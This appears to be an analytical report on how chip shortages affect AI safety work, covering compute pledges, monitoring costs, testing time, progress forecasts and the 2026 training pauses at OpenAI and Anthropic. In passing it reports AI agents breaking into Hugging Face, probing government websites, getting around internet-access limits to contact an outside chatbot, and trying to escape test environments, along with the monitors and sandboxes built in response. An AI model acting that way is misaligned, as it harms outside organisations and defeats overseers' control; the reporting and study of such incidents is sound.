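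The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't settle the matter either, because the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise about compute. Musk's claims concerned the company's charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," ABC News reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

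### What monitoring costs in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI greatly increased the compute it uses for one kind of safety work. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards mainly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

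OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its stronger models can use tools, along with all inference on Astra. It previously monitored only the riskiest runs. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The 20% is a share of the compute used for the monitored inference, not of OpenAI's total compute. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 300,000 of them for inference that it monitors. Monitoring then needs another 60,000, or 6% of the total. If the developer has no chips to spare, monitoring has to run on the same 300,000, which leaves 250,000 for the agents. The agents then get a sixth less done, which a manager under pressure to deliver will notice.

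A percentage like this grows with the work being monitored, unlike a fifth of a fixed stock. If that work quadruples, so does the compute for monitoring it, unless the developer finds a method that needs less compute or checks less of the work. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving, but it doesn't replace alignment research like the Superalignment team's, which looked for ways to build models that wouldn't misbehave. A company that draws both from one safety budget could end up doing less of that research as monitoring grows.

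### Moving people to safety work

Anthropic also moved staff. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining or reinforcement learning to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had returned by early summer.

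Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes these transfers alongside changes Anthropic made after disclosing three security incidents in July, but Anthropic says the transfers came first. The company had concluded in the spring that the risks were growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers.

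The transfers came only a week or so after Anthropic cut customers' usage at busy hours, so the shortage evidently didn't stop it from giving security more people. They are weaker evidence about compute, because Anthropic hasn't reported how many chips it reassigned along with the staff. Some of the engineers also worked on reliability, which Anthropic had commercial reasons to improve after weeks of outages.

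Anthropic's account also describes a shortage of human reviewers. By spring 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them for flawed scorers and other faults. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, so more chips would not have cleared the backlog. Some reviewers also wrongly dismissed the warnings. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

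### Did testers get less time?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to safety-test its newest models from months to days. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for automated tests, which finish sooner on more chips, but less convincing for manual testing, because experts need time to notice something odd and follow it up. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wrote that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that the model might have performed better with more effort from the testers. A short test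 can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, not a lack of chips. The 400,000 chip-hours in the earlier example would cost at most $1.2 million at $3 an hour, a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. A chip shortage could delay tests for a few days if nobody had reserved the machines, but it can't plausibly explain a cut in testing time from months to days.

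Later that month, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under it, the company won't release a model that reaches the "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For the more serious "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. These rules make some safety work a condition of release, which protects that work when chips are scarce. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, and the requirement to reduce a risk "sufficiently" doesn't commit the company to spending any set number of days on it.

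OpenAI first applied the stricter rule to Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It expanded its tests of the model's safeguards and security controls, and slowed development until the right protections were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was willing to delay an important model when its own results pointed to the highest level of risk, but this is little evidence of how long testers get with a model whose results don't raise that concern.

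### What can outside researchers use?

Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Such testers usually reach a developer's private models over the internet, so the tests run on chips that the developer controls. Developers can also restrict access for reasons unrelated to compute. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models because of the July incidents, and resumed them after asking testers to follow stricter practices.

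Researchers without such an arrangement can study open-weight models, but large ones need a lot of hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 20 of them, which means using three eight-chip servers. Renting those 24 chips for a month costs about $26,000 to $53,000 at the rents used earlier, not counting any training.

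Some governments provide compute directly. The National AI Research Resource, which the United States launched as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on public and donated computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and safety researchers share the machine with scientists in many other fields.

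The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a scheme specifically for alignment research, started in 2025 with £15 million in funding and offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At $3 an hour per chip, those credits would rent about 250 H100s for a year, one-fortieth of the 10,000 in the estimate for the Superalignment team. Public machines have an advantage in a shortage because the government has already bought them. Higher rents reduce what cloud credits can buy, but not the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

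### Was scarcity the cause?

OpenAI was short of chips when it refused the Superalignment team's requests. On 14 November 2023, three days before the board dismissed Altman, it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers because it couldn't keep up with demand. Kahn's five sources said compute became harder to get after the fight over Altman. That suggests the team suffered for Sutskever's part in the fight, but product demand also jumped in those weeks, and other research teams may have had more trouble getting chips too.

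The best way to tell whether scarcity or managers' priorities explain the refusals would be to compare how often managers refused the Superalignment team and how often they refused other research teams, but no such comparison is public. Scarcity would be a good explanation if the refusal rates were similar, but not if safety requests were refused much more often, which would point to priorities.

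The people who left mostly blamed priorities. Leike resigned after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" (Goldman, 2024), and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Aschenbrenner described "reprioritization" after November 2023. By August 2024, nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left, according to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). These witnesses had fallen out with the company or lost confidence in it, so they may have been quick to see a refusal as indifference. Still, their accounts agree with one another and with Campbell's later testimony.

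OpenAI's leaders might accept that priorities changed but deny that safety work lost out. After Leike's posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", with more emphasis on models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes makes the case for this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but grants that critics have good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may find it easier to influence the result, but they lose their own budget, and outsiders can no longer tell how much compute goes to their work.

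Competition is harder to separate from scarcity, because rivalry is one reason developers want so many chips. But competition could also weaken safeguards at a developer that has chips to spare. When OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The events of 2026 also count against scarcity as the main cause. Compute was still short when OpenAI accepted the 20% overhead for monitoring, but its agents had since attacked another company, and its own rules now required stronger safeguards before it could continue developing Astra. Scarcity forces a developer to refuse some requests for compute, but its managers choose which ones. They seem most likely to protect the safety work they need to release a model or prevent an embarrassing incident, which leaves long-term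 research and outside researchers most exposed to cuts.

It would be easier to check whether developers protect safety work if they published how much compute it gets. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives no breakdown that would let readers calculate safety's share. Clearer promises would also help. For example, OpenAI could have promised alignment research 5% of all the chip-hours it used each quarter. In July 2023, this would have entitled researchers to less compute than a fixed fifth of the 2023 stock. If compute grew fourfold each year, it would have entitled them to the same amount as the fixed fifth by July 2024 and 16 times as much by July 2026.

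## Does a delayed training run give safety work more time?

A shortage of chips or power can delay dangerous capabilities as well as safety research. If developers train their strongest models later, safety researchers have longer to prepare for them. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose compute grows more slowly also runs fewer or smaller experiments, so it finds better training methods more slowly. The argument that delay gives safety work more time is strongest for a slowdown that lasts years and affects everyone, and much weaker for a single late run, because the developer can catch up while it waits.

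### A forecast of progress with less compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay progress in AI agents. It uses METR's measure of progress, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes in half its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

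Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithms × training compute)

yearly change in algorithms ∝ algorithms^(1 − β) × (experimental compute)^λ

"Algorithms" means how much a developer gets out of each FLOP, and F is a function that converts the product into a time horizon. β reflects how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Since time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, the equations imply that their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, for example from fourfold a year to twofold, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

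METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), illustrates this. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 has a time horizon of 39 minutes, which is about eight doublings short of a month's work. At the past rate of 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If compute grew half as fast, it would take 9.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Ten times as much training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This relationship held fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened slightly at the high end. The researchers don't consider this decisive, since they inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks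 and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

The forecast of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these projections, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028, then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
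| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because agents reach the easier ones before the slowdown has much effect. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

These delays depend on a slowdown that hasn't visibly begun, since OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Newer evidence suggests that compute isn't the only thing that determines how fast models improve. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's spending on compute was then growing about fourfold a year. Compute alone could explain the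 change only if that spending had previously been growing about twofold a year. METR's researchers believe much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the work.

### Can research labour replace missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute for experiments, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. METR was less strict in its original study, expecting limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

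An appendix to the forecast adds labour to the model. It uses an estimate for OpenAI in which a 10% increase in research staff improves algorithms about twice as much as a 10% increase in experimental compute. Even so, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without labour in the model. Labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because extra researchers can't replace the chips in the training run.

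By the same formula, if a developer's compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, its research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep progress at its old pace. No company can hire that fast for long, but AI agents that do research might supply the labour.

Whether this would work depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The appendix assumes a value of 1. Plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute if the value is above 1, but extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips if it is near 0. In another 2025 paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got about 2.6 from one version of their model and about 0 from another.

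The two versions differ on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, a fixed stock of chips allows more tests every year as algorithms improve, but if they have to test it near full size, each test takes more compute as the largest models grow. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that AI researchers could get much more from the same chips by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. But small tests can mislead, as they can with the text filters described earlier.

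No one has settled this by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing their results. METR's finding at Anthropic somewhat supports Davidson's view, although Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a chip shortage would reduce both their labour and the compute for their experiments.

### A larger jump after the wait

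A developer that postpones a run usually keeps receiving chips and improving its methods. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run of 5e27 FLOP starts six weeks late, while its stock of chips triples every year and the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. By then it has about 13% more chips and needs about 11% less compute. The run takes 94 days instead of 120, so the developer finishes the model 16 days late instead of 42.

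The developer can also use the extra chips to train a stronger model. After a six-month delay, a 120-day run on the larger fleet with better methods would be equivalent to using about 2.9 times as much compute as the original plan. The next model would then be a bigger step up from the last, and safety researchers would have no model in between on which to find problems while the stakes were lower. However, this jump only brings the developer back towards its old trend. The delay still postpones the next model, and the developer can keep the run at its planned size.

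A shortage can lead to a similar jump, depending on its cause. When a substation is late, months of chip deliveries may be waiting in a warehouse, and they can all be switched on when the power arrives. No such stock of finished chips builds up if memory makers can't supply enough HBM.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a six-week delay to pretraining at Anthropic while other research continued. In the model, this pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and expects AI to automate much of AI research. The effect would be larger if progress depended more on big pretraining runs than he assumes.

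He expects more from a 14-day waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve its successors, because it applies to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. If Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

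### What can researchers study in the meantime?

More time helps only if researchers can use it well. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying the risks then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

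A delayed training run gives safety researchers more time to work on problems that already appear in today's models. If a problem appears only in a stronger model, delaying the model delays research on it by the same amount. Researchers can begin on versions that the developer saves partway through training, but a shortage delays those too. For such problems, the useful time is the period between researchers' first access to the model and its release.

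A late run can shorten the testing period before release. Suppose a developer plans 60 days of testing, but a chip shortage makes the run finish 51 days late. If the developer keeps its release date because a competitor is about to launch, only nine days remain for testing. There is no public case in which a chip shortage clearly caused this, but a developer whose run finishes late will be under more pressure from rivals to cut testing short.

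### What stopped in the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to delay training in 2026, so their pauses show how a developer uses the time when missing chips aren't the cause of the delay.

On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Altman said the company needed to meet the right standards of alignment, security and monitoring because progress was "now extremely rapid", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run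 on 28 August.

The measures interrupted safety work too. OpenAI had stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. Many projects had to wait for more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to these first, so they probably lost less time than other research.

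*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company as shifting resources towards safety, but OpenAI hasn't published how many chips it moved. Any spare chips would soon have had other uses. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan.

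OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Because the pause covered evaluation, it probably also stopped some safety tests. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

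Anthropic's summer pause was narrower, halting higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks while other training continued. Axios reports that Anthropic wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs agents. The company also briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which interrupted safety work too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the new monitoring system ends a task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. By the end of August, most of the halted training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending human review or better monitoring.

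In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken to slow down. One was to wait until January to begin pretraining its next model, at least six weeks later than the November start it had planned. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others.

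Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because only Anthropic knew the original date, but it accepts that the schedule changed in some way. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The independent evaluators who now have employee-like access to Anthropic could in principle confirm the dates.

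| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What went to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest run until 28 August | smaller training runs and tests | safety projects got secure environments first; no figures for chips |
| OpenAI, September | training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | not fully disclosed | work on additional safeguards; no figures |
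| Anthropic, summer | higher-risk environments for several weeks; some cybersecurity tests | most other training | time for monitoring and sandboxes; no figures for chips |
| Anthropic, November to January | pretraining of the next model | other research and existing products | dozens of staff, then more than 100 others; no figures for chips |

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also kept releasing models for a while, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, but has since paused the general release of new advanced models. Of the four pauses, the pretraining delay gives the clearest evidence that safety work gained people, but none shows that it gained chips.

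### Why a shortage frees fewer resources

A developer that chooses to wait still has its chips. If the developer of the hypothetical run postpones it by six weeks, that frees about 1.2 billion chip-hours on its 1.2 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that would be enough to run the 400,000 chip-hours of safety tests described earlier about 30 times. Managers decide how much goes to safety, and they could instead give all of it to customers or to experiments on more capable models.

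During a shortage, no usable chips are free for safety research. In the earlier example with 30% of the chips missing, the training run occupies the rest for an extra 51 days. Giving a safety team some of those chips during that time would delay an already late run further. Chips without electricity are idle, but safety researchers can't use them either.

Engineers who are waiting for a building to open could fix security problems or help clear a backlog of unreviewed reinforcement learning environments, like the one at Anthropic. But the developer may prefer to have them port software or look for other ways to start the run sooner. Anthropic's 2026 transfers show that a company can quickly move pretraining staff to safety work when its leaders want to.

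### Is any slowdown worth having?

Some people who want AI development to slow down would still welcome a shortage, because much of the preparation for stronger AI doesn't need a developer's chips. Legislators can pass laws and outside organisations can hire and train evaluators while companies wait for memory chips. Similarly, Amodei thinks deliberate slowdowns would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

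A worldwide memory shortage also slows many developers at once, without requiring them to agree to a pause or verify that others are keeping to it. If only one developer pauses, its rivals can catch up, and Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A shortage doesn't slow all developers equally, though, because the richest can outbid the others for the available chips.

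Lifland would go much further. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, probably with an international agreement. His group favours legal limits on the compute that developers use for AI research. Unlike an ordinary shortage, these limits could exempt safety work, if regulators could tell it apart from other research.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were "a good first step". He wants slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders, and he wants companies to use the time to build serious preventive controls. A shortage can't meet those conditions by itself, because it ends when suppliers deliver, whether or not the controls are ready. Anthropic, by contrast, says it will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety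 by January.
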